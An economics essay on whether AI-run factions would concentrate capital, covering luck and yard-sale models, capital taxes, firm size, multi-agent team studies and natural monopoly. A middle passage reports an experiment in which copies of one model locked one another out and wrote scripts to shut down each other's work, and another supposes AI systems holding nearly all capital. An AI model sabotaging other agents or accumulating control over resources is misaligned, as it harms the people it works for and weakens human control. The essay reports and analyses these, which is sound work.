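Two investors who are equally wrong can still end up with very unequal shares of wealth. Suppose the true chance is 50 percent, and A believes 60 while B believes 40. Each bet multiplies or divides their wealth ratio by 1.5 with equal probability. Neither has an advantage, yet after 2,500 bets the chance that one of them holds over 99 percent of their combined wealth is more than 80 percent. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) finds that in a market with infinitely many small traders, lucky traders with incorrect beliefs can even displace skilled ones.

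### Luck

Luck can concentrate wealth even when traders have no beliefs that could be wrong. In *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (2002), the physicist Anirban Chakraborti simulated 1,000 traders who met in random pairs. In each trade, both staked as much as the poorer of the two owned, then divided the pool at random. After 15 million trades, more than 99 percent of the traders had nothing.

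In a common version of the "yard-sale model", a fair coin decides the winner of each toss, and the stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer party's wealth. Suppose A and B start with 50 each, the fraction is 20 percent, and each wins twice.

| Round | Stake | Winner | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 1 | 10.00 | A | 60.00 | 40.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | A | 68.00 | 32.00 |
| 3 | 6.40 | B | 61.60 | 38.40 |
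| 4 | 7.68 | B | 53.92 | 46.08 |

B wins as often as A but ends up poorer, because its losses come at higher stakes than its wins. A win and a loss together multiply the poorer party's wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Each bet is still fair, because B has a small chance of a long winning streak that would make it the richer party.

*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one party must end up with everything. The proof uses the sum of squared shares, which is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a different scale. A fair bet of *w* percentage points raises the index by 2*w*² on average, so the first bet in the table raises it from 5,000 to 5,200. The index cannot exceed 10,000, so the stakes must eventually shrink to nothing. Since each stake is a fraction of what the poorer party owns, this can happen only if every party but one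 has almost nothing left.

A party's chance of ending up with all the capital equals its initial share, because fair bets never change anyone's expected share. A would have a 30 percent chance and E a 10 percent chance. Börgers and Greengard point out that betting more cautiously does not change these odds.

Slightly better odds for the poor are not enough to prevent capital from concentrating. In *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, the mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a game in which a player gains 20 percent on heads and loses 17 percent on tails. The average gain is positive, but five heads and five tails turn $100 into $98.02. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) cites a proof that a large enough bias towards the poorer party prevents concentration. When gains and losses are both 20 percent of the poorer party's wealth, that party must win more than 55 percent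 of the time to prevent it.

Redistribution is more effective. Suppose A has 90 and B has 10, and a government takes 1 percent of each party's wealth after every bet and divides the proceeds equally. A pays 0.9, B pays 0.1 and both receive 0.5, so B gains 0.4. An unlucky bet typically costs B only about 0.2, so B tends to recover. Börgers and Greengard note that any such tax, however small, rules out a single owner, because everyone receives an equal share of the proceeds. This guarantee is weak, however. With five factions and a 1 percent tax, each is sure of only 0.2 percent of the total, so one could still hold 99.2 percent at times.

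The rich also have advantages such as cheaper loans and better financial advice. Boghosian represents these advantages with a number ζ, which biases the coin towards the richer party, and redistribution with a number χ. If ζ is greater than χ, a vanishingly small fraction of the population holds a share 1 − χ/ζ of all wealth. The best fit to American data for 2016 has χ = 0.036 and ζ = 0.050, which makes that share 28 percent, ignoring a small adjustment for debt. The model fits three decades of American data to within a sixth of a percent. But it has three adjustable numbers, and a close fit doesn't show that luck produced the distribution.

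Careful investors would also refuse most yard-sale bets because they are risky and have no expected gain. Börgers and Greengard interpret the transfers as pricing errors in ordinary trades, which usually benefit both sides. The economist Gabriel Zucman told The Pudding (2022) that the model seemed relevant as a simple statistical description of wealth, though it is more general than what economists tend to use.

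*Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 2000) treats luck somewhat more realistically, as random investment returns. Everyone's wealth grows or shrinks at random, and everyone spends a fraction J of their wealth each year on what others produce. Rich people spend more, so part of their wealth flows back to the rest. If everybody trades with everybody, this flow always prevents a few people in a large population from holding most of the wealth. If each person trades with only about four others, it fails to do so when J/σ² falls below roughly 0.3, where σ measures how much returns vary. Preventing that concentration then requires people to spend about 0.3 percent of their wealth a year if σ is 10 percent, and about 5 percent if σ is 40 percent.

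A leading faction's self-sufficiency also matters in this model. If it makes its own chips, power and robots, it buys little from others and so keeps its lucky gains. The effect of a capital tax in the model depends on what happens to the revenue. If the state keeps the revenue and also taxes income, the capital tax can even increase inequality.

### Accumulation without workers

The models of skill and luck leave out capital's need for workers, which has counteracted inequality for most of modern history. When capital grows faster than the number of workers, the return on capital falls and wages rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel therefore reject the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inherited wealth has tended to concentrate without limit in the past. But they think it will do so once robots can replace workers.

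Under full automation, capital's share of income would rise from its historical range of 20 to 40 percent towards 100 percent. Inequality would then depend on who owns the capital. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax, the essay suggests that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person receives all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

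Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising from there because the rich save more and can make investments that are closed to others. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Much of a technology company's value lies in knowledge that outsiders cannot easily assess and that would lose value if published, but large investors can afford to examine it privately. If a few investors held most wealth, companies would also have less reason to pay for a public listing. AI might reverse this trend by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings, though they doubt that the advantage of the rich would disappear.

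Investment skill would matter less, because everyone with the same budget could eventually buy equally good AI advice. A large holder could still spread the cost of that advice over more capital. Saving habits might also last longer. Heirs now squander many fortunes, but an AI system could be much easier to bind to reinvesting. Legal trusts already do something similar for families.

Full automation may affect the number of capital owners most by ending new savings from work. In Becker's model, the impatient household loses its capital despite falling returns. In reality, each generation saves some of its wages and becomes a new group of capital owners, and entrepreneurs sometimes overtake old fortunes. Under full automation, a faction without capital would have no comparable way to start accumulating it.

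### Three replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions whether capital would accumulate without limit. Albrecht argues that investors keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and their impatience, meaning their preference for consuming now rather than later. Rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete, so depreciation might be 30 percent a year. With impatience at 3 percent, unlimited accumulation would require the return to stay above 33 percent no matter how much capital had built up. If the return fell below that, capital's share of income might stop rising at 70 or 80 percent.

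This is a serious objection to the claim that wages will become a negligible part of income, but it gives much less support to the claim that capital will have many owners. Albrecht's model assumes that all savers are equally impatient. If some need a net return of 3 percent and others need 5 percent, accumulation stops when the return falls to 3 percent, and the less patient savers will have been selling since it fell below 5 percent, as in Becker's result.

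Ben Thompson replies in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will always want things from other people, such as art, companionship and podcasts, and will pay for them. He also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material wants are satisfied, and expects ideas about property to change then. Whether property rights last is largely a political question, but demand for human work would directly affect who owns capital, because people who earned wages could save and buy some.

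Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, concedes that even a mild preference for human work could keep wages high as a share of income. Once machine-made goods are abundant, people may value another concert more than twice as many goods. But many things other than human work will stay scarce, including land, historical artefacts and people's time. Mining alone accounts for 1.2 percent of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 percent. Spending on armies, lawsuits and marketing may also keep growing, because each side wants more of them than its rivals have. Trammell adds that a single owner who never tires of accumulating could in principle drive capital's share of income to 100 percent. An AI faction might well be such an owner, and it has no particular reason to prefer human work.

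In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows obviously if people keep control of their capital and everyone respects property without limit, but sees little reason to expect either. If AI systems can own property, those that invest on their own account should earn the best returns and eventually hold nearly all capital. This matters greatly for people but affects the number of factions less, since a faction may consist entirely of AI systems. The objection doesn't show whether one AI system or a thousand would hold the capital.

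### One owner or a class of owners

Trammell and Patel themselves predict a class of owners, with almost everything going to those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth. The Gini coefficient cannot show how large this class would be, because it would be practically 1 whether one person owned everything or a hundred people out of eight billion owned equal shares.

If the leading factions reinvested everything and used equally good AI, differences in saving and skill would probably still leave several of them. Luck could still make one much richer than the others, but diversification would make this very slow. If A and B start out equal, each owns only its own business, and the returns of the two businesses vary independently by about 20 percent a year, then after roughly 260 years there is a one-in-three chance that one of them holds more than 99 percent of their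 combined wealth. If each instead keeps 90 percent of its wealth in the same fund and 10 percent in its own business, reaching that chance takes a hundred times as long.

Such a fund can hold only assets that are for sale. The fastest-growing AI companies may be private, and a faction may refuse to sell shares in itself. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay also argues that rapid change creates new forms of capital, and that investors who lack inside information cannot just buy a little of everything. So diversification would work best among large factions that all have access to the same private investments, which again favours a small class of owners over a broad one.

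### Taxes

A tax can stop concentration even when one faction always saves more. Suppose A and B again grow at 30 and 24 percent, but a government takes a fixed percentage of each one's capital every year and divides the proceeds equally between them. If neither changes its saving, A's share settles at a level that depends on the tax rate.

| Annual tax on capital | A's long-run share |
|---|---|
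| None | approaches 100% |
| 1% | about 90% |
| 2% | about 83% |
| 5% | about 70% |

A modest tax therefore lets B keep some capital, but less than A. The rate would have to be about 11 percent to keep A's share below 60 percent.

Whether ownership concentrates also depends on the type of tax. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel discuss a flat tax on consumption, with equal payments to everyone. This tax doesn't discourage saving, but ownership still becomes completely concentrated if larger investors earn higher returns. A faction that reinvested all its income would pay nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer a progressive tax on capital itself. They also suggest a minimum rate of spending, which would work like a 100 percent tax on saving above some limit. A faction could evade the minimum by counting its research as spending.

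In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) favour a basic income funded by taxes. This would support people without capital, but they would become owners only if they saved some of the money.

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would lead savers to build less capital, which would lower wages. That is a real cost wherever people still work. Among factions whose only income is from capital, the tax would slow growth but still narrow the gap between A and B, unless B cut its saving much more than A did.

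Owners can also avoid a tax on capital by putting new investment in another country, although existing equipment rarely moves. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes about a decade of redirecting new investment before a low-tax country has twice as much of an investor's capital as a high-tax one. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes a year. Robot factories would not need a local workforce, and some could operate in international waters or in space. Governments would therefore need to cooperate closely on a tax just when a country that stayed out could grow fastest.

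### Splitting

A faction can also split into several owners if copies of its AI come to have different goals and each takes part of the capital. Suppose A, with 30 percent of the capital, splits into three equal parts. The original five factions become seven, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls from 2,250 to 1,650, which is below the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated.

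In the yard-sale model, splitting A once only delays the outcome. Each of A's three parts has a 10 percent chance of ending up with everything, so one owner still wins, and the chance that it descends from A is still 30 percent. Repeated splitting can prevent concentration. When A grows at 30 percent and B at 24 percent, A doubles in size relative to B about every 15 years. If A and each of its successors split in half that often, A's descendants would together own almost everything, but none would be more than about twice as large as B.

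Trammell and Patel argue that when capital provides all income, parents with many children leave each of them a smaller fortune, so having more children doesn't give a family a larger share of the world's wealth. Similarly, an AI faction can copy itself for almost nothing, but each copy needs chips and power, and the faction has only so much capital to divide among them.

A faction that cares about its goals would presumably try to avoid splitting in this way, since each part would use its share of the capital for different goals. Splits might still result from copying errors, quarrels among human owners, or a distant branch adapting to local conditions. Factions that prevented splits would gradually become the largest single owners, even if they had no better AI, saved no more, and were no luckier than the others.

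## How large a single AI-run organisation can grow

Even if a faction avoids splitting, it usually becomes harder to run as it grows. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production through prices, and why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that both methods have costs. To buy a part from another company, a firm has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. Making the part itself avoids most of this work but gives its managers one more thing to manage. A firm therefore grows until organising one more activity internally would cost as much as buying the result.

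If firms kept getting more efficient as they grew, up to the size of the whole economy, the largest faction would have lower costs than any rival. But if firms were most efficient at 1 percent of the economy, a faction with 30 percent of the economy would gain nothing by running its share as one organisation. It could still own thirty separate companies, so a limit on the size of an organisation doesn't by itself limit how much one owner can hold.

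### Costs that rise with size

Many of the costs of running a large firm come from conflicting interests. Employees may hide their mistakes, and managers may hire more people than they need because a big department brings status. Firms limit such behaviour by paying for audits, bonuses and supervisors, who also need supervision.

Information also gets lost as it passes through the hierarchy, a loss that the economist Oliver Williamson modelled in 1967. Suppose each manager directs ten people, and each layer carries out only 90 percent of what the layer above intended. With 1,000 workers, a firm needs three layers and achieves 0.9³, or 73 percent, of what its head wants. With a million workers, it needs six and achieves 53 percent.

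A simple formula shows how such costs can limit a firm's size. If q is the percentage of the economy's output that a firm supplies, the part of its cost per unit that depends on size is

F/q + kq

where F stands for costs that don't rise with output, such as designing a chip, and k measures how costly coordination is. The second term assumes that total coordination costs grow with the square of the firm's size, as the number of pairs of workers does. Cost per unit is lowest when q = √(F/k). If F and k are equal, the most efficient firm supplies 1 percent of the economy.

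### Why a merged firm cannot just copy two separate ones

In 1985 Williamson posed a puzzle about what limits a firm's size. Suppose firm A buys a company that packages chips and promises to intervene only when doing so would raise their joint profit. The merged firm should then do at least as well as the two separate ones, and sometimes better. Since A could repeat this with every company in the economy, there should be no limit to its size. Williamson called this policy "selective intervention" and asked why real firms cannot follow it.

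He answered that the merger itself changes people's incentives. The packaging company's former owner kept the profits and so took good care of the machines. After the sale, the same person is a manager on a salary and bonus, and may run the machines too hard because A pays for the wear. A also controls the accounts that determine the bonus, so the manager has reason to doubt that good work will be rewarded. A's executives may also interfere for their own reasons, even if they promised not to.

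Friedrich Hayek described a different obstacle in 1945. Much of the knowledge an economy uses is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle today or which customer can wait a week. No central office can collect all of it. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. When a tin mine closes, manufacturers on other continents can start using less tin knowing only that its price has risen.

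Williamson's obstacle depends on managers who want something different from their employer. Hayek's would remain even in a firm where everyone was perfectly loyal.

### Copies that share one goal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, observes in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that large firms have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output. Firms nevertheless stop growing because coordination costs among people rise faster than the number of people. Dai then imagines a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants.

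A company staffed by copies of one AGI with the same values would not need bonuses or audits against cheating, and a worker with bad news would report it. Almost all the costs that come from differing values would disappear, while the advantages of size would remain, so such companies could grow much larger. Dai sees no reason, purely in terms of efficiency, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy. It would be enough for every copy to be loyal to the same person, so the AGI wouldn't need a grand goal of its own.

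Loyal workers would also help a firm keep its secrets. In a passage that one of Dai's readers quotes, Bostrom points out that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. A more unified organisation might therefore slow the spread of knowledge that lets followers catch up.

Dai expects AGI to do better in this respect than the emulations of human brains that Hanson and others have studied. A firm staffed by emulations would have to choose between copying one loyal person for every job and hiring the best people for each job, who might have different values. Copies of an AGI could probably learn different jobs while keeping the same goal.

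How much larger firms would become depends on how far the coordination cost falls. In the formula above, the efficient size grows only with the square root of the factor by which k falls.

| Coordination costs removed | Most efficient size |
|---|---|
| None | 1% of the economy |
| 90% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 100% |

Removing "almost all" coordination costs could mean anything from a moderately larger firm to a single firm for the whole economy. If 99 percent of the costs disappeared, E, with a tenth of the economy, would be exactly the right size, and A would do best to run its holdings as three separate organisations. The square root follows from the assumption about pairs of workers. A different assumption would give different sizes, but the remaining costs always matter more as the firm grows.

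### What loyalty does not solve

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but doubted that conflicting values are the main problem in large firms. When he worked at large companies, his goals had not differed from his employer's, but the company's plan was too large and complex to understand. Communicating such a plan to AI workers could still take a lot of resources, even if they were loyal.

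Dai replied with a model from Hanson in which each division runs like a separate company, and a chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Nobody needs to understand the whole plan. This is selective intervention, and loyal copies would remove Williamson's objection to it. Such a copy running the packaging division would look after the machines without owning them, and would either believe a promise of non-interference or not care about it.

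Shah next objected that the divisions would survive or fail together, so the firm would lose the information that comes from watching some companies succeed and others fail. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, and the chief executive could close any that lost money. But Shah pointed out that if a division is the only producer of something, there is no other producer to compare it with. A faction could keep several competing divisions to allow comparison, but it would give up some of the savings from size.

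By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest harm firms more than other coordination problems do. Dai was less certain. Hanson had remarked that even people with perfectly matching values might coordinate quite poorly, but Dai could not find where Hanson had explained why. An obvious candidate is the dispersed knowledge Hayek described. Honest copies can answer any question truthfully, but someone has to know which question to ask, and processing the answers takes time and computing power.

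Shah and Dai also disagreed about whether competition would force anyone to adopt the most efficient form. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts that some countries will place all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete those that don't. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear if nobody went to war. Dai conceded that it wouldn't disappear, but thought it would fall steadily behind in resources and bargaining power. Dai also recalled that many people in the West had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

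### Scale without a lead in AI

The ability to run larger firms efficiently doesn't obviously favour one faction over another. If factions A to E all have equally good AI, each can staff itself with loyal copies and remove the same internal conflicts. On this view, the argument leads to a single dominant power only if one faction has AI that the others lack, and its dominance would then come mostly from that lead in AI.

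This reply is right if the advantages of size run out at 10 percent of the economy, because all five factions are already that large. But if efficiency keeps rising with size, A has an advantage over E just because it started bigger, and the reply is too strong.

Suppose every tenfold increase in size raises the return on capital by a twentieth. If A earns 30 percent a year, E, at a third of its size, earns about 29.3 percent. If both reinvest everything and A keeps earning 30 percent, A becomes 99 times as large as E after roughly 300 years, during which A's capital doubles more than a hundred times. If each tenfold increase raises the return by a fifth instead, A reaches that ratio in about 85 years. A head start in size can therefore substitute for a lead in AI, but it works slowly unless size brings large advantages.

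### Copies that disagree

Dai's argument also assumes that the copies keep the same goal, and copies whose goals diverge could weaken a faction even if it never splits. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of AGIs that work together, expects such a group to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal ability. The group is difficult to retrain because it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may disrupt the others at first, and then learn to stop because the joint result got worse.

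Copies of an AI system can come into conflict even if they remain identical. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to lock one another out and write scripts that shut down one another's work.

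The outcome varied considerably by model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A firm that supplied a third of the economy would give so many orders that some could conflict, even if it was well run and tried to avoid this. The experiment shows that copies of the same model can work towards different goals, but it didn't measure how often conflicts would arise among copies that all knew they worked for the same owner.

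Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a shared project. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. If a firm of copies followed a bad investment rule, every division could likewise lose money at once. Five factions that used five different AI systems would be less likely to fail together, and the survivors could buy the assets that the others were forced to sell.

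The firm could reduce this risk by varying its workers' instructions, experience or underlying models. But the more the workers differed, the harder it would be to ensure they all still wanted the same thing.

### Cheaper dealing between firms

AI also makes it cheaper to buy from someone else, the alternative that Coase described. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe that AI agents could very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance. An agent can collect hundreds of quotes, negotiate with many suppliers at once and keep going for months. They expect significant shifts in what firms make for themselves and what they buy, but don't predict that firms will shrink overall.

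Suppose an AI-run organisation can make a cooling system for 100 plus 10 in internal coordination costs, or buy it for 100 plus 14 in the costs of finding and dealing with a supplier. Making it saves 4. If AI cuts both kinds of cost by 90 percent, making it is still cheaper, but only by 0.4. If internal costs fall by half and the costs of dealing with suppliers fall by 90 percent, buying becomes cheaper, at 101.4 compared with 105 for making it.

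How large an AI-run firm grows depends on whether the cost of coordinating work inside it falls further than the cost of contracting with outsiders. Loyal copies favour the large firm, because an outside supplier still has reasons to hide its true costs, however cheaply its agents negotiate. But if both costs become very small, the choice between doing work in-house and buying it hardly affects profits, and a network of independent factions could produce almost as efficiently as one organisation.

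Shahidi and colleagues also describe ways in which AI could make markets work worse. Agents that can apply for jobs or send offers at almost no cost may overwhelm the recipients, and sellers may deliberately make their prices confusing. The chapter does not consider superintelligent AI, so it applies better to the next generation of agents than to an economy that AI factions run by themselves.

### How teams of AI agents perform

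Developers already run teams of AI agents, and several studies measure what happens as the teams grow. Most compare a larger team with a smaller one or with a single agent. None compares one large team with several independent teams that trade with one another, a comparison that would test Dai's argument.

One reason larger teams can do worse is that their agents have more communication to process. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises with the number of agents and then falls, while the amount of text they must process grows with the square of their number. On logic problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older model, fell by 27 percent as the team grew from one agent to eight. Ten agents who all talk to one another form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. But a leader with 999 helpers who talk only to the leader needs just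 999 connections, so the quadratic growth comes from having every agent talk to every other.

Agents also struggle to combine information that is spread among them. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits the facts of a problem among several agents and compares their success rate with that of one agent that has all the facts. Teams of two solved 15 to 49 percent fewer problems than the single agent, and on the harder tasks, teams of fifty solved 80 to 100 percent fewer.

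Anthropic found something similar in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 percent.

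The problem tested here is close to Hayek's, and the results show that honesty and a common aim don't solve it. They are weaker evidence that large firms will lose to small ones. No single agent could hold all the facts about an economy, so no one could use the fully informed agent that serves as the benchmark. Independent companies would also have to exchange information. Prices might convey it better than discussion does, but *Silo-Bench* doesn't test that.

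Agents can fail to help one another even when their interests don't conflict. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping. When the number of agents rose from 10 to 20, most models completed more tasks in total, but the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent and that of o3-mini from 95.4 to 46.8 percent. The agents apparently had trouble handling all the requests in time.

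Identical agents may also add little to one another's work. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that accuracy improves with the first few copies of an agent, but the gain from each further copy quickly falls towards zero. The copies reason in similar ways, so later ones tend to repeat what the others have said. This limits a team whose members all work on the same question, but it is weak evidence of a limit on a firm that gives each copy a different job.

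The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. Extra agents help less when a single agent is already good at the task, and errors spread more easily in teams without a central check on the work. *PACE* (2026) reports that, in the later journal version, adding agents made results worse once a single agent's accuracy exceeded about 45 percent.

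*PACE* also gives reasons to doubt such a threshold. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains look smaller near the top. Multiplying the odds of success by 2.25 takes an agent from 40 to 60 percent, but takes one that starts at 80 percent only to 90. This could explain why gains shrink, but not why they become losses. A more serious problem is that the high and low starting scores came from different tests, so the type of task might explain the difference in results. The same study found that teams did well on financial reasoning, which divides easily into parts, and badly on planning in which each step depends on the last.

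### Newer models and larger teams

Much of this evidence comes from outdated models, and newer ones coordinate better. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in twelve hours. As teams grew, the share of proposed changes accepted into the shared program fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent work in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined real collaboration with a high rate of accepted changes. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

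Teams have done better on work that is easy to divide. In a search for security flaws in 15 software projects, 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws, and they built tools and began to specialise without being told to. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. But the coordinating team was free to search more widely, and in the parts that both groups searched, their efficiency was similar.

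The largest test in this group involved a thousand agents. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, a problem solved by a researcher's platform that kept a shared record of what remained to be proved. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that one lead agent and 999 helpers had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with only general tools and a shared database. The larger team generated a third as much text as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long.

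This shows that a thousand copies can divide up a very complex task and combine the results without a human manager, but not that a thousand work better than a hundred. The second team had a newer model and started with 47 intermediate results from the first proof, and the report describes no smaller team under the same conditions. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because a program checks every step and no agent has to trust another's work. A company choosing where to build a factory may not learn for years whether it was right.

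Better organisation can also make a large team more efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that limiting which agents communicate with each other keeps overhead under control as teams grow. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) of the software company Cursor compared an older and a newer system for coordinating agents that build a database program from scratch. The newer one delivered similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor was testing its own product, but the result fits the other evidence that the limits on size depend heavily on design.

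Training may further raise the limits on an organisation's size. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that many existing teams of AI agents use elaborate instructions to coordinate agents that were trained to work alone, and that this is unlikely to last. Firms cannot redesign human workers in this way and can only change how they are organised.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He concludes that adding agents mostly increases speed, while their ability to solve harder problems improves very little and may stop improving altogether. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, mentions a possible counterexample in his introduction, which is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Many people credit that solution to a large swarm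 of agents.

Even if Naam is right about hard problems, this would do little to limit the size of firms. Large companies mostly do routine work in large volumes, and a firm that does it faster or more cheaply will grow without solving anything a single agent couldn't. Naam's conclusion would matter more for research, because a faction with ten times as many agents would not make ten times as many discoveries.

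A thousand agents is a small organisation compared with Walmart, which employs about two million people. The studies can show which coordination problems appear first and which ones better models reduce, but extrapolating their results to an organisation that runs a third of the world economy would be little more than a guess.

### A century of growing companies

Companies offer a much longer record of what happens when coordination becomes easier. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann used tax statistics to measure the size of American corporations from 1918 to 2018 in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). Since the early 1930s, the largest 1 percent of corporations have increased their share of all corporate assets from 70 to 97 percent, and the largest 0.1 percent have increased theirs from 47 to 88 percent.

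The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In an earlier draft, from 2021, Kwon and colleagues found that its timing and extent in each industry closely matched investment in research and information technology. This is consistent with better tools for managing information letting firms grow larger. But research and software are also fixed costs that large firms can spread over more sales, so the match doesn't show that coordination became easier.

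The economy in these figures is also not close to having one owner, because the largest 0.1 percent consists of thousands of companies. If 5,000 equal companies held 88 percent of all assets, they would contribute less than 2 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, compared with 2,250 for factions A to E. Real companies are far from equal, so the true figure is higher, but still far below the level of an oligopoly. Antitrust law was in force throughout the period, so the data cannot show how large companies would have become without it.

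Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power. They note that concentration in a particular product or local market may fall while concentration in the whole economy rises, because large firms enter one another's markets. Profits as a share of sales show no long-term trend. Studies of only the very largest companies, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends in concentration. For human-run firms, at least, being large seems to have become more useful, though being among the very largest may not have.

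## Winner-take-all markets and natural monopoly in AI

Most large companies of the past century had rivals of similar size, but some markets have room for only one seller. Towns rarely have two water networks, because a second set of pipes would cost as much as the first and carry half the water. If the same is true of AI models or computer chips, one faction could become the only supplier of something all the others need, even if it was no better run than they were.

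### When one firm is cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms that split the supply between them. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the total into Q₁ and Q₂. Suppose that training an AI model costs $1 billion and that answering everyone's questions for a year costs $5 billion, no matter who answers them. One company can do all of this for $6 billion. Two companies would have to train a model each and would spend $7 billion between them.

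A high fixed cost creates a natural monopoly only if a firm's other costs don't rise too quickly with its size. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory at full capacity, where a second company may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first could. If cost per unit is F/q + kq, as in the discussion of firm size, one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two until demand exceeds about 1.4 times the output at which cost per unit is lowest.

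Several firms may still compete in a natural monopoly, because buyers' money can pay for more than one set of fixed costs. Suppose the price falls by 1 for every extra unit on the market, and the first unit would sell for 10 more than it costs to make. Economists often assume Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce while taking the others' quantities as given. With n firms, each sells 10/(n + 1) units and earns 10/(n + 1) on each of them. Its profit before fixed costs is therefore 100/(n + 1)², and it can stay in business only if this covers its fixed cost F. This limits the number of firms to

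n + 1 ≤ 10/√F

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that can survive | Price above unit cost | Fixed costs of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 25 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The market is a natural monopoly in every row because a single firm would pay the fixed cost only once. In the first row, nine firms waste 8 on duplicated fixed costs, but a single firm would charge 5 above unit cost instead of the 1 that nine firms charge.

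The number of survivors also depends on how hard firms compete. In Bertrand competition, firms with identical products keep undercutting one another until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. Two firms then cannot recover even a tiny fixed cost, so one must eventually leave. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the market for AI models came close to this, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. Customers benefit from low prices and many sellers, but neither is good evidence that the sellers will last.

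### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

If the market in the example had four times as many buyers, profits would quadruple and there would be room for 19 firms instead of nine. In 1991 the economist John Sutton explained why growing markets often don't attract new firms in this way. Firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and spending more is more profitable when there are more customers to win. If each firm's fixed cost rises from 1 to 4 as the market quadruples, there is still room for only nine firms.

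In one of Sutton's models, buyers compare products by their quality per dollar, and a firm that wants quality u must spend u to the power β. Each firm improves its product until further spending no longer pays, and new firms enter until no profit is left. The number of firms then follows from

n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

The size of the market does not appear in this equation. What matters is how expensive it is to outdo a rival.

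| Cost of doubling quality | Firms that can survive |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 3 |
| 100 times as much | 5 |
| 1,000 times as much | 6 |

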